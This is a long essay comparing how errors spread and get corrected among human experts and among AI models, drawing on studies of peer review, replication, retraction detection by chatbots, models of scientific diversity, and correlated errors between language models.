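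Success isn't assured. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given in an earlier batch, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Finding the experts' error also doesn't correct the models that learned it from them. A model that finished training in September 2026 and can't search the web will presumably keep describing the hypothesis as widely believed.

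### Why a machine-checked proof settles the matter

Both companies also produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Someone states the claim in exact terms, then writes the proof in steps small enough for the software to test. The software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps, whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote it.

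People still have to check that the formal claim means what its author intended (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), because even a perfect proof of the wrong statement would not settle the question. Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result. The speed it states is slightly weaker but still refutes the hypothesis.

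Human checking is less thorough than outsiders might expect. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs, and says you sometimes have to trust the authors and other readers. A journal recently published a claimed proof that SAT, the general form of the dinner puzzle, requires close to exhaustive search. Allender and Williams replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) that the argument made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. Lean would not have accepted the proof unless that assumption was stated explicitly.

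Verifying a proof in Lean, a computer proof checker, gives experts a reason to accept a result before they understand it. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a theorem in quantum computing but left a stronger version open, which OpenAI's AI has now proved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the new proof was correct because it had reportedly been verified in Lean, though he still needed time to digest it.

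Most contested questions can't be checked this way. For example, someone could write a valid formal proof that sleeping with the head raised prevents migraines, starting from the premises that it lowers pressure in the head and that lower pressure prevents migraines. Lean would accept the proof, but the neurologists who disagree about this sleeping position would still dispute the premises.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was therefore an unusual expert error. Mathematicians already agreed on what would refute it, so they had little left to argue about when a refutation appeared.

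### Gradual and all-at-once correction

When there is no decisive way to check an answer, a model's main remaining advantage over human experts is that its developer can change it for all users at once.

Suppose every expert in a field is wrong about something, and each year 10% of those still mistaken change their minds. After *t* years the mistaken share is 0.9ᵗ, so after five years 59% are still wrong and 41% are right. If you pick two experts at random, the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.41 × 0.59, or about 48%.

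Now suppose everyone asks one model instead. It starts with the same error, and each yearly release has a 10% chance of fixing it. After five years, there is a 41% chance that every user gets the right answer and a 59% chance that every user gets the wrong one. The expected share of people with the right answer is the same as before, but all users now get the same answer.

| Years | Experts who are right | Chance that two experts disagree | Chance the model is fixed, one release a year | Chance the model is fixed, two releases a year |
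|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 19% | 31% | 19% | 34% |
| 5 | 41% | 48% | 41% | 65% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 65% | 88% |

With two releases a year, the chance of a fix within five years rises from 41% to 65%, but users still never disagree. In a quicker profession, where 19% of the mistaken experts changed their minds each year, 65% would also have done so after five years, but two members would still disagree 45% of the time. Making a model faster to correct therefore does not make its errors more visible in the meantime.

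Visible dissent is useful because it shows people they need to look further. A patient who gets a second opinion in year five has about an even chance of learning that doctors disagree, whereas two users who compare the model's answers learn only that it is consistent. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* makes a related argument against relying on centralised AI systems to pass information to the public, because people who contest each other's claims do this better.

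Dissent among experts also harms people who ask only one. In year ten, 35% of the experts are still giving the wrong advice, whereas fixing a model corrects the advice it gives to everyone.

The example exaggerates the model's uniformity. Real answers vary with the wording of the question, and users can compare models from different companies, which helps if those models make different mistakes. Users can also learn from a model's answer that experts disagree, without needing a second opinion. That would remove much of the disadvantage, provided the model can identify disputed questions.

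### Noticing the error and knowing the truth

The chance that a release fixes an error could be as low as 10%, because someone has to notice the error first. Mullainathan's supporters might think this figure is far too low, since a company that knows about an error can surely correct it. But suppose that before each release there is a 25% chance that someone notices the error, a 50% chance that the developer then works out the right answer, and an 80% chance that the change works. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance of a fix. Making the change work every time would raise this only to 12.5%, and the five-year chance of a fix from 41% to 49%. Doubling the chance that someone notices would raise the five-year figure to 67%.

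Ease of editing, the most striking part of Mullainathan's argument, therefore matters least when people rarely notice the error or can't agree on the answer. Both of his studies had good benchmarks. The researchers could compare the health algorithm's risk scores with how sick the patients were. In the résumé study, they didn't need to know who the best candidate was, because similar résumés should get similar responses whatever the name at the top.

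The résumé method works on contested questions too. A tester can describe a budget plan to a model, attribute it first to one party and then to the other, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the model's judgment is faulty, whatever the merits of the plan. But a model that misjudges the plan in the same way both times will pass the test.

Critics raised a similar problem soon after Mullainathan's essay appeared. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) describes a split between people who wanted to fix biased systems and others who wanted to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions. Fortune (2019) reported on a study of 19 companies that sold hiring software. Manish Raghavan, who led the study, accepted that the software might be making clients' workforces more diverse, but said recommending more people doesn't guarantee recommending the right ones. A developer can remove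 a measurable bias and still not know whether the new answers are correct.

### When the change is a new error

A change to a model that reaches all its users can also make right answers wrong. Costello and colleagues' truth instruction was one line of text, and a designer could just as easily write the opposite. In their last experiment, they told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Of Gemini 3 Pro's supporting claims, 88.6% were false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and 3.6% of its claims were false. Some models therefore resist such instructions, but they found no safeguard that all four shared.

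New releases can also introduce errors by accident. Suppose each release has a 10% chance of fixing a wrong answer and a 5% chance of spoiling a right one. In the long run, the model will have the right answer 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) of the time, or 67%. Releasing new versions twice as often doubles the rate of both fixes and accidents, so the model reaches 67% sooner, but the long-run figure stays the same. Experts can also be persuaded to give up correct views, but they usually don't all do so at once.

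Developers can improve that figure by testing each new version on questions that earlier versions got wrong. If this cut the chance of a new version replacing a right answer with a wrong one from 5% to 1%, the model would be right 91% of the time in the long run. Such tests are easy to repeat, but developers have to decide which answer counts as a pass. If they choose wrongly on a contested question, the test will protect the error in every later release.

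## Peer review and retraction, and whether they reach a model

An editor at a scientific journal sends a manuscript to specialists, often two or three, who look for problems and advise on whether to publish it. If a false claim gets through, other researchers can repeat the study, and the journal can retract the paper. Each of these safeguards misses some errors. Even when a claim has been corrected, an AI model can learn it without learning about the correction.

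### How many errors reviewers catch

In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors each. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor asking them to sign their reports changed the number of errors they found.

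*Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishers, describes a larger trial that Sara Schroter and colleagues published in 2008. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three accepted papers, then sent the papers to more than 600 BMJ reviewers. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper.

An editor with several reports will do better than these averages suggest. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing any given error, and they miss errors independently, together they will find 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of the errors, which is about six of the nine. The real figure is probably lower, because specialists often overlook the same errors.

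It is hard to pick better reviewers. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, describes a study in which no type of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed. It also cites a 2003 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which compiles medical evidence. That review found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research. But researchers have run few randomized trials of peer review, so this finding partly reflects a lack of evidence either way. Tests that use planted errors also can't measure how much care authors take because they know reviewers will read their work.

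Reviewers who read only the manuscript can't detect some errors. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce the results of 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the authors' final dataset. They could fully reproduce only 28% from the raw data, and could not reproduce 37% from it at all. The results they couldn't reproduce may still be right, since an author can clean data properly and document it badly, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the manuscript alone whether that had happened.

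### Repeating the study

Replicating a result means testing the same claim with data that the original researchers didn't use, while reproducing it means getting the same result again from the original data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual standard, which requires a statistically significant result in the original direction, 49% of the papers replicated.

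The effects were also much smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Some shrinkage was likely even if the original research was sound, because the researchers chose only positive results to replicate, and a study is more likely to get a positive result when chance exaggerates the effect.

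A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The new study may differ from the old one in an important way, or it may be the one with an unlucky sample. The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as success, and ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 criteria the researchers tried. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed the data and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle the matter. Combining each pair of studies showed some effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method, but the size was usually closer to the replication's. Many of the original claims may therefore be exaggerated rather than false.

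Judging by citations, researchers respond only weakly to failed replications. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) examined 228 papers and estimated that a failed replication was associated with an average 14% fall in citations to the original. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* examined 95 replications and found little evidence that citations adjusted. These results may be compatible, because a 14% fall would be easy to miss in a sample of 95.

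A citation can also be a criticism, so *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* separated favourable from unfavourable citations of four psychology findings that large, multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted. After the replications, favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly.

Papers that fail to replicate may even be better known than those that replicate. Lab Manager describes research from UC San Diego which found that they received about 16 more citations a year, and that the gap remained after the replication results came out. Perhaps surprising findings attract more attention and are more likely to be wrong. The Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication* gives the example of a 1975 psychology paper on the "illusion of control". A 2021 replication with more than 10,800 participants,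 17 times as many as the original, did not support it. The replication received 42 citations in four years, while the original was still getting about 200 a year.

Some authors may not know about the replication. The researchers behind FLoRA, a library of replication attempts, have written a protocol for a randomized trial in which they would notify authors who have posted preprints (papers put online before peer review) about replication studies and measure the effect.

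### After a journal retracts a paper

A retraction is a much clearer signal than a failed replication, but the reasons for it vary. Journals retract papers mainly for plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and mistakes, according to *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025). Only misconduct and mistakes usually give readers a reason to doubt the finding. Earlier research reviewed in the same paper found that papers are cited less after they are retracted, but that most of the later citations are still positive.

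*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) gives two examples of papers that were still cited after retraction. One is a paper on soy labels and taste by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell food researcher, which the journal retracted in April 2017; 19 of its 94 citations came after that. The other is a 2015 paper on TIGIT, a protein that helps regulate the immune system, which the journal retracted in July 2024 because of falsified data; 60 of its 529 citations came after that. The TIGIT paper's citation rate fell from roughly 50 a year before the retraction to 27 a year after it. Some of the later authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared, and the rate might have fallen anyway as the paper aged.

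The other 469 citations came before the retraction, and the papers containing them stayed as they were. A researcher new to the subject can start with recent work, while a model in training may learn from the older papers as well.

### What a model learns about a retraction

The text of a retraction notice appears in few places. The journal puts it on the paper's page or publishes it as a separate document with its own identifier, and some databases copy it. The original claim may appear in hundreds of papers, as well as in news stories, textbooks and blog posts. A model's training data therefore contains the claim far more often than the notice. Even if the model learns something from the notice, it may not connect the retraction with the paper's title or with other statements of the claim.

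Thelwall and colleagues tested whether a model would take retractions and similar problems into account when judging papers. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the titles and abstracts of 217 widely discussed papers. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had been corrected or had attracted serious concerns. The model rated each paper's quality 30 times, on the scale of one to four stars that British universities use for research. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average rating was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

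The researchers never asked the model whether the journal had retracted the paper, "because that's not what a user would do," as Thelwall told The Scientist. They also gave it no web access, so it had to rely on its training data. Only eight of the 217 papers first attracted serious concerns after its training ended, so concerns about the other 209 could have appeared in that data.

In a follow-up test, they took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. In 66% of cases it answered that the claim was true, partly true or consistent with research, and in 1% it answered that the claim was false. It isn't clear how many of those answers were wrong, because a claim can be true even if the paper that supported it was retracted. One clear error concerned "the earliest known species of cheetah". Scientists had named the species from a single fossil, which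 turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

The model was more careful about COVID-19. Of the 61 claims, it expressed doubt every time about only five, three of which concerned ivermectin, face masks or vaccination. People have widely corrected claims on these subjects, so the corrections may have appeared in the training data often enough for the model to learn them. OpenAI may also have trained it to be cautious about public health, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

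In the 2026 study, Thelwall then asked models directly whether each of 161 retracted papers had been retracted. The journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, yet OpenAI's GPT OSS missed 82% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 missed 84% and DeepSeek's R1 missed 88%. The models' answers often cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the title or abstract, which suggests that the models were searching the prompt for a notice rather than recalling one.

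The three models had learned something, though, because all three recognized the same 14 retractions, where chance would have produced about half a paper on average. But they also missed many of the same ones. None of the three reported a retraction for 125 of the papers, so asking a second model would have added little.

When a model did report a retraction, its reasons were usually wrong. One model invented a retraction notice for a sound mathematics paper, including accusations of copied text and figures. Such false alarms were rare. Thelwall gave the models the titles and abstracts of 34,070 sound papers, and they produced 28 false alarms in about 48,800 usable answers.

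Even so, a model's report of a retraction would be weak evidence, because retractions are rare too. Suppose journals have retracted one paper in 1,000, and a user asks about 100,000 papers. A model with the best detection rate, 18%, and the average false-alarm rate would correctly flag 18 of the 100 retracted papers and wrongly flag about 57 others. Only about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

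Models are more likely to mistake a paper for a retracted one when its author has many other retractions. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, 50 of his unretracted papers, and work by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes.

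The chatbots were apparently judging the papers partly by Boldt's reputation. A human editor might do the same, and it's sensible to be wary of an author with that record, but reputation doesn't show which papers the journals retracted. When the researchers repeated the test with seven of the chatbots three months later, some described papers as "worth double-checking" instead of giving a verdict. Metze considered this useless in practice. It would at least be honest advice from a chatbot that hadn't checked, unless it said the same about every paper on the list.

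### Showing the model the notice

Models can usually use a retraction notice when it is in the prompt. Thelwall and colleagues found this by accident when they submitted two notices in place of abstracts and the model gave those papers average ratings of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. In Thelwall's later study, three papers in the supposedly sound set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the three models recognized the retraction in eight of nine answers. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the main problem is getting the notice into the prompt.

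Retrieval can bring retractions to a model if the system searches records that include them. MIT Technology Review reported on a test that used 21 retracted papers to check research tools. Consensus, a search engine that answers questions from scientific papers, cited 18 of them without a warning. The company then added retraction data from several sources, including publishers and the Retraction Watch database. In a repeat test with the same papers in August 2025, Consensus cited five.

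Web access alone doesn't ensure that a retraction reaches a model. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose ten of the most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

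| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in overviews or article lists without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

Claude came second for complete sets of right answers, but it included six retracted papers in its overviews or lists without a warning. A tool may be able to find a retraction when asked but fail to check when nobody asks. This matters because someone exploring a topic has no reason to suspect a particular paper.

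ScienceOS, Consensus and SciSpace, the three tools built for research, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them search fixed databases that their makers rarely update. The scoring was also strict. A tool that described a retracted paper as "heavily criticized" got no credit, though that description would have warned most readers.

An AI tool can also leave a retraction out of its answer even when the document is clearly marked as retracted. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes how the research tool Elicit handled one retracted article. The word "RETRACTED" appeared throughout the plain-text version, and Elicit linked to a copy with a retraction stamp on every page, but its summary didn't mention the retraction. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay tried eight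 tools on a well-publicized retracted paper. Some flagged the retraction, while others summarized the study as usual. Tay also points out that users upload their own PDFs, which won't carry the notice if they were downloaded before the retraction.

These tests are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced many of the models. The newest examples are the two cases McIntosh and Agrawal published in October 2026. When they asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, it named Wansink's paper as "the most directly relevant", nine years after the retraction. When they asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, it recommended the paper with the falsified data. Two examples can't show how often this happens, and ChatGPT may handle most retracted papers correctly, but they do show that the problem persists in recent versions.

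Developers could prevent this failure fairly easily. Most papers have a unique identifier, so software can look up each paper an answer cites and, if it has been retracted, add a warning or remove the citation before the user sees the answer. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend such checks because they consider it unrealistic to remove the information from the trained model.

The checks wouldn't help when the model repeats a claim without citing a source. One of Thelwall and colleagues' 61 claims was that green coffee extract reduces obesity. Someone who asks a chatbot for ways to lose weight might get a list that includes the extract but cites no paper for the software to look up.

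They also wouldn't help much with most contested questions, where there's no notice to find. A failed replication, for example, doesn't add a notice to the original paper. A model that searches for the illusion of control has to find the 2021 study among all the papers that cite the 1975 one, and then judge which is better. A cautious answer would describe both, which the model can do only if the search returns both.

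### Are people any better?

Thelwall's offline models couldn't look anything up, so they should be compared with researchers who have to say from memory which of the 161 papers had been retracted. A researcher who can open the journal's website would have an unfair advantage, because the retraction notice there is hard to miss. Thelwall didn't test any people, but specialists might plausibly do well in their own field and badly in every other.

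Chatbots with web search should be compared with authors who could have checked whether a paper had been retracted but cited it anyway. Evidently many did, since Wansink's paper gained 19 citations after its retraction. But citation counts leave out everyone who saw the notice and dropped the paper, so they can't give the share of authors who missed it. Tests of chatbots do measure how often they miss a retraction, but only for a few papers. Nobody can tell from these figures whether a chatbot is more likely than a working scientist to miss a retraction.

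Human and AI errors differ more clearly in how they spread and how they are corrected. An author who cites a retracted paper puts the error in one article, where a reviewer may catch it, while a chatbot can recommend the same paper to anyone who asks. But Consensus went from citing 18 retracted papers to five because one company changed its data, and journals have no comparable way to update thousands of authors at once. This supports Mullainathan's view that software is easier to fix than people, at least for errors that someone has already found and listed.

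### Reviewing a model's answers

A chatbot's answers can't go through ordinary peer review, because the model writes each one after the user asks. Developers test the model on sample questions before release, and people or other models rate some of its answers during post-training. This is more like testing a new doctor on sample cases than checking each diagnosis.

Sampling a model's answers catches common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose a model gives a particular piece of wrong advice once in every 50,000 answers, and its developer samples 10,000 answers before release. The sample has an 18% chance of containing the error. If its reader, like Schroter's reviewers, has about a 30% chance of noticing the error, the developer has only about a 5% chance of finding it. Once the model is answering ten million questions a day, about 200 people a day will get the wrong advice. On a contested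 question, even a reader who notices the claim may not know that it is wrong.

A second model could check every answer before the user sees it, which would come closer to peer review. Thelwall's study suggests how this can go wrong. The same three models read thousands of published articles and had to report any clear errors in the research methods, leaving out anything they were unsure about. Gemma reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal. Thelwall checked the reports on 30 articles and found only two cases that seemed serious and plausible. Human reviewers miss most of the errors in a paper, but a reviewer who objects to nearly every paper doesn't help an editor choose between them. Newer models may be much better at this, since Nie and colleagues found that models improved faster at judging answers than at producing them.

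Outside researchers also test models after release, as in all of these studies, but they publish slowly compared with new releases. Labenbacher and colleagues finished testing in September 2025, and their paper came out the following May. A developer can reasonably reply to such a paper that the model has changed. A flawed article stays the same until the journal corrects or retracts it, so its author can't make that reply.

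When a developer does fix a wrong answer, it doesn't usually publish a notice listing the error. Someone who doubts an old paper can look it up and find that the journal has retracted it, but an old chat still contains the wrong answer, with nothing to show that the model would now answer differently.

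## Rival schools and rival models

A journal can retract a paper only after someone finds a problem with it. People who think the paper's conclusion is false, such as members of a rival school, often have the most reason to look for one. If nobody holds a rival view, a mistaken claim can survive for decades even if no one was careless.

AI models might act as rivals too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models separately, so someone who doubts one model's answer can ask another. How much the second answer helps depends on error correlation, the extent to which the two models tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

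### Why a field should hedge its bets

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, but by 1804 chemists had abandoned the theory. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that the whole change happened at noon on 23 April 1787. Until then the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and every rational chemist believes in it. Then Antoine Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the numbers, and every chemist changes sides on hearing about it. Each of them has followed the evidence, but Kitcher calls this a badly run community because, with the evidence so close, it would be better to have some chemists working on each theory.

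He works out the best split for chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. In one version, a method's chance of success rises quickly with the first few people who use it, then more slowly:

*P*(*n*) = *p* × (1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

Here *n* is the number of people using the method, *p* is its chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists and two methods, at most one of which can work. For both methods *k* is 0.2, while *p* is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the worse one. If all 20 chemists use the better method, they have a 59% chance of success. If 12 use it and eight use the other, the chance rises to 79%.

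Chemists who each choose the more promising method will all choose the same one, so they won't reach this split by themselves. Kitcher suggests that ambition can help. If everyone whose method succeeds has an equal chance of winning a prize, a crowded method becomes less attractive. In this example, prize-seekers would settle with 15 on one method and five on the other, where nobody gains by switching, and the community would have a 76% chance of success. Ambition doesn't help when a method needs many people before it makes progress, because nobody wants to be the first to try it, though the head of a laboratory can bring a whole team along.

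Kitcher thinks science can also benefit from people who are more stubborn than the evidence warrants. Joseph Priestley probably defended phlogiston for longer than was reasonable. In the 1920s and 1930s Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Priestley was wrong and du Toit was right, but nobody could be sure of either at the time.

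### When everyone hears the news at once

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model of what happens when scientists have to learn this from their own results and each other's. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors choosing between two drugs:

1. Every doctor knows that the old drug works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but for all they know it could be slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of confidence in it.
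2. In each round, every doctor prescribes whichever drug they currently think is better.
3. They see their own results and those of the doctors they are in touch with, and adjust their confidence by Bayes's rule.
4. The rounds continue until everyone prescribes the old drug or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better.

If everyone goes back to the old drug, nobody learns anything more about the new one, so the mistake is permanent.

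To see how sharing can cause this, suppose the new drug works for 60% of patients, but the doctors think the figure might be only 40%. Under Bayes's rule, each recovery multiplies the odds that the drug is better by 1.5, and each failure to recover divides them by 1.5. Of ten doctors, only Mehta and Ruiz prescribe it, and each is 60% confident in it. Mehta is unlucky, and only three of her ten patients recover. Five of Ruiz's ten recover, which is no evidence either way.

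If all ten doctors share their results, they see eight recoveries in 20 patients. Mehta's and Ruiz's confidence in the drug drops to 23%, the others become more doubtful, and nobody prescribes it again. If each doctor instead hears only from two neighbours, and Mehta and Ruiz aren't neighbours, Mehta still gives up on the drug but Ruiz keeps prescribing it. Since the drug is better, her later results will probably persuade her neighbours to try it, and their results may persuade others.

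Sharing results can also keep people from abandoning a good idea. If nine of Ruiz's patients had recovered, hearing about them would have stopped Mehta from giving up. But when Zollman simulated groups of three to ten, groups whose members had more connections agreed faster and were more likely to agree on the worse option.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that this result holds only in a narrow range of cases. Zollman had set the two success rates at 50% and 50.1%, while they tried rates of up to 70% for the better option, groups of up to 100, and up to 6,000 trials per person in each round. Having fewer connections helped only when the group was small, each person ran few trials per round, and the two options were almost equally good. Otherwise it just slowed everyone down. Some contested questions may well fall within this range, since strong evidence would probably have settled them.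 Even then, collecting more data before deciding might work better than keeping scientists apart.

Disagreement can also last too long. Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a minority view alive can also delay agreement on a good theory.

### The bacteria that nobody was looking for

Philosophers often illustrate Zollman's model with the history of stomach ulcers. In the nineteenth century, some researchers suspected that bacteria caused them, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings, but his method couldn't reliably detect the spiral bacteria that live there. In the usual story, Palmer's paper was so widely read and influential that everyone stopped testing the bacterial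 theory for about 30 years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall then discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) tested this story in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a similar term. Most researchers had apparently dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer published anything.

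Researchers had several reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Earlier claims about particular bacteria hadn't replicated, surgeons could treat ulcers fairly well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and many doctors blamed stress. Radomski and colleagues also argue that when a flawed study spreads widely, more people have a chance to spot the flaw. Palmer cited a paper in which two researchers had already warned about the staining method he used. Radomski and colleagues doubt that history offers a better example of harm from sharing results too fast.

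Their search missed papers that were in other languages or mislabelled by the database, but the gap between four and 145 is large. The case now supports Kitcher's worry better than Zollman's. By 1950 almost nobody was working on the rival theory, so hardly anyone had a reason to look for bacteria using a better stain.

If three companies had trained language models on the medical literature of 1953, the models would have learned from mostly the same papers. All three would probably have blamed peptic ulcers on acid or stress, so a patient who asked all three would have received the same wrong answer.

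*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically when this happens in programs that sort things into two classes. Some errors depend on random choices made during training, so training again on the same data can produce a program that gets the answer right. Others come from something missing in the data, in which case every program trained on those data may make the same error, and only more data will reliably help.

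### Wrong in the same way

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice exam questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing among them would have produced a match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

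Models from the same company shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Someone who consults the two best models may therefore get a less independent second opinion than someone who consults two mediocre ones, though the best models will be right more often.

Shared errors also make models worse at catching each other's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it scored less accurate models too high, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever they matched its own.

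*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. On the paper's exam, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote often rejected a right answer that some model had given. A vote among geologists in 1930 would have rejected du Toit's view too. A rival school has to win by producing evidence and arguments, which a count of answers leaves out.

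Models still disagree a lot. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering 14 subjects, and found that they disagreed on 16% to 76% of the questions, depending on the pair. Even models with very similar scores often gave different answers. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, since two models can share more errors than chance would produce and still differ on many questions. A user who compares two models will often learn that one of them is wrong, but the comparison won't reveal the errors they share.

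### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Models might share errors because some questions are hard and have tempting wrong answers. Two students who have never met may both fail the hardest question in an algebra exam, and even choose the same wrong option, for this reason.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) The researchers estimated how hard each question was, including how tempting each wrong option was, and then tested whether models still agreed more than expected. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models now agreed slightly less than expected.

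But the estimates of difficulty came from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will count those questions as hard and treat the agreement as normal. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed to have almost nothing in common. The similarity reappeared when they added other companies' models. On the second leaderboard, which had a wider range of models, they concluded that some real similarity remained, apparently connected with who made each model. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement, so researchers have to choose a baseline and defend it.

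The choice of baseline makes little difference to someone who wants a second opinion. If both models are wrong because the question is hard, the second still won't correct the first. The baseline matters more when comparing models with people, because people also get hard questions wrong. It also affects what developers should do, since training more varied models won't help much if any sensible reader would make the same mistake.

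### Three models, about one opinion

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured shared errors in forecasts instead of exam answers. In the first of its three studies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, all of which had since resolved. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 70% for something that didn't happen was an error of +0.7.

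The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions where this seemed likely. The mean correlation was then 0.78.

A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent opinions. If *n* sources are equally accurate, and the errors of each pair have correlation *r*, then averaging their answers removes as much random error as averaging this many independent sources:

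*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Spiro's three models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent opinions. Spiro cites earlier research that put the correlation between people in a crowd at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.2), or about 2.1 independent opinions. Adding more sources eventually stops helping, because the result cannot exceed 1/*r*.

| Sources consulted | Effective opinions at *r* = 0.77 | At *r* = 0.44 | At *r* = 0.2 |
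|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| No limit | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

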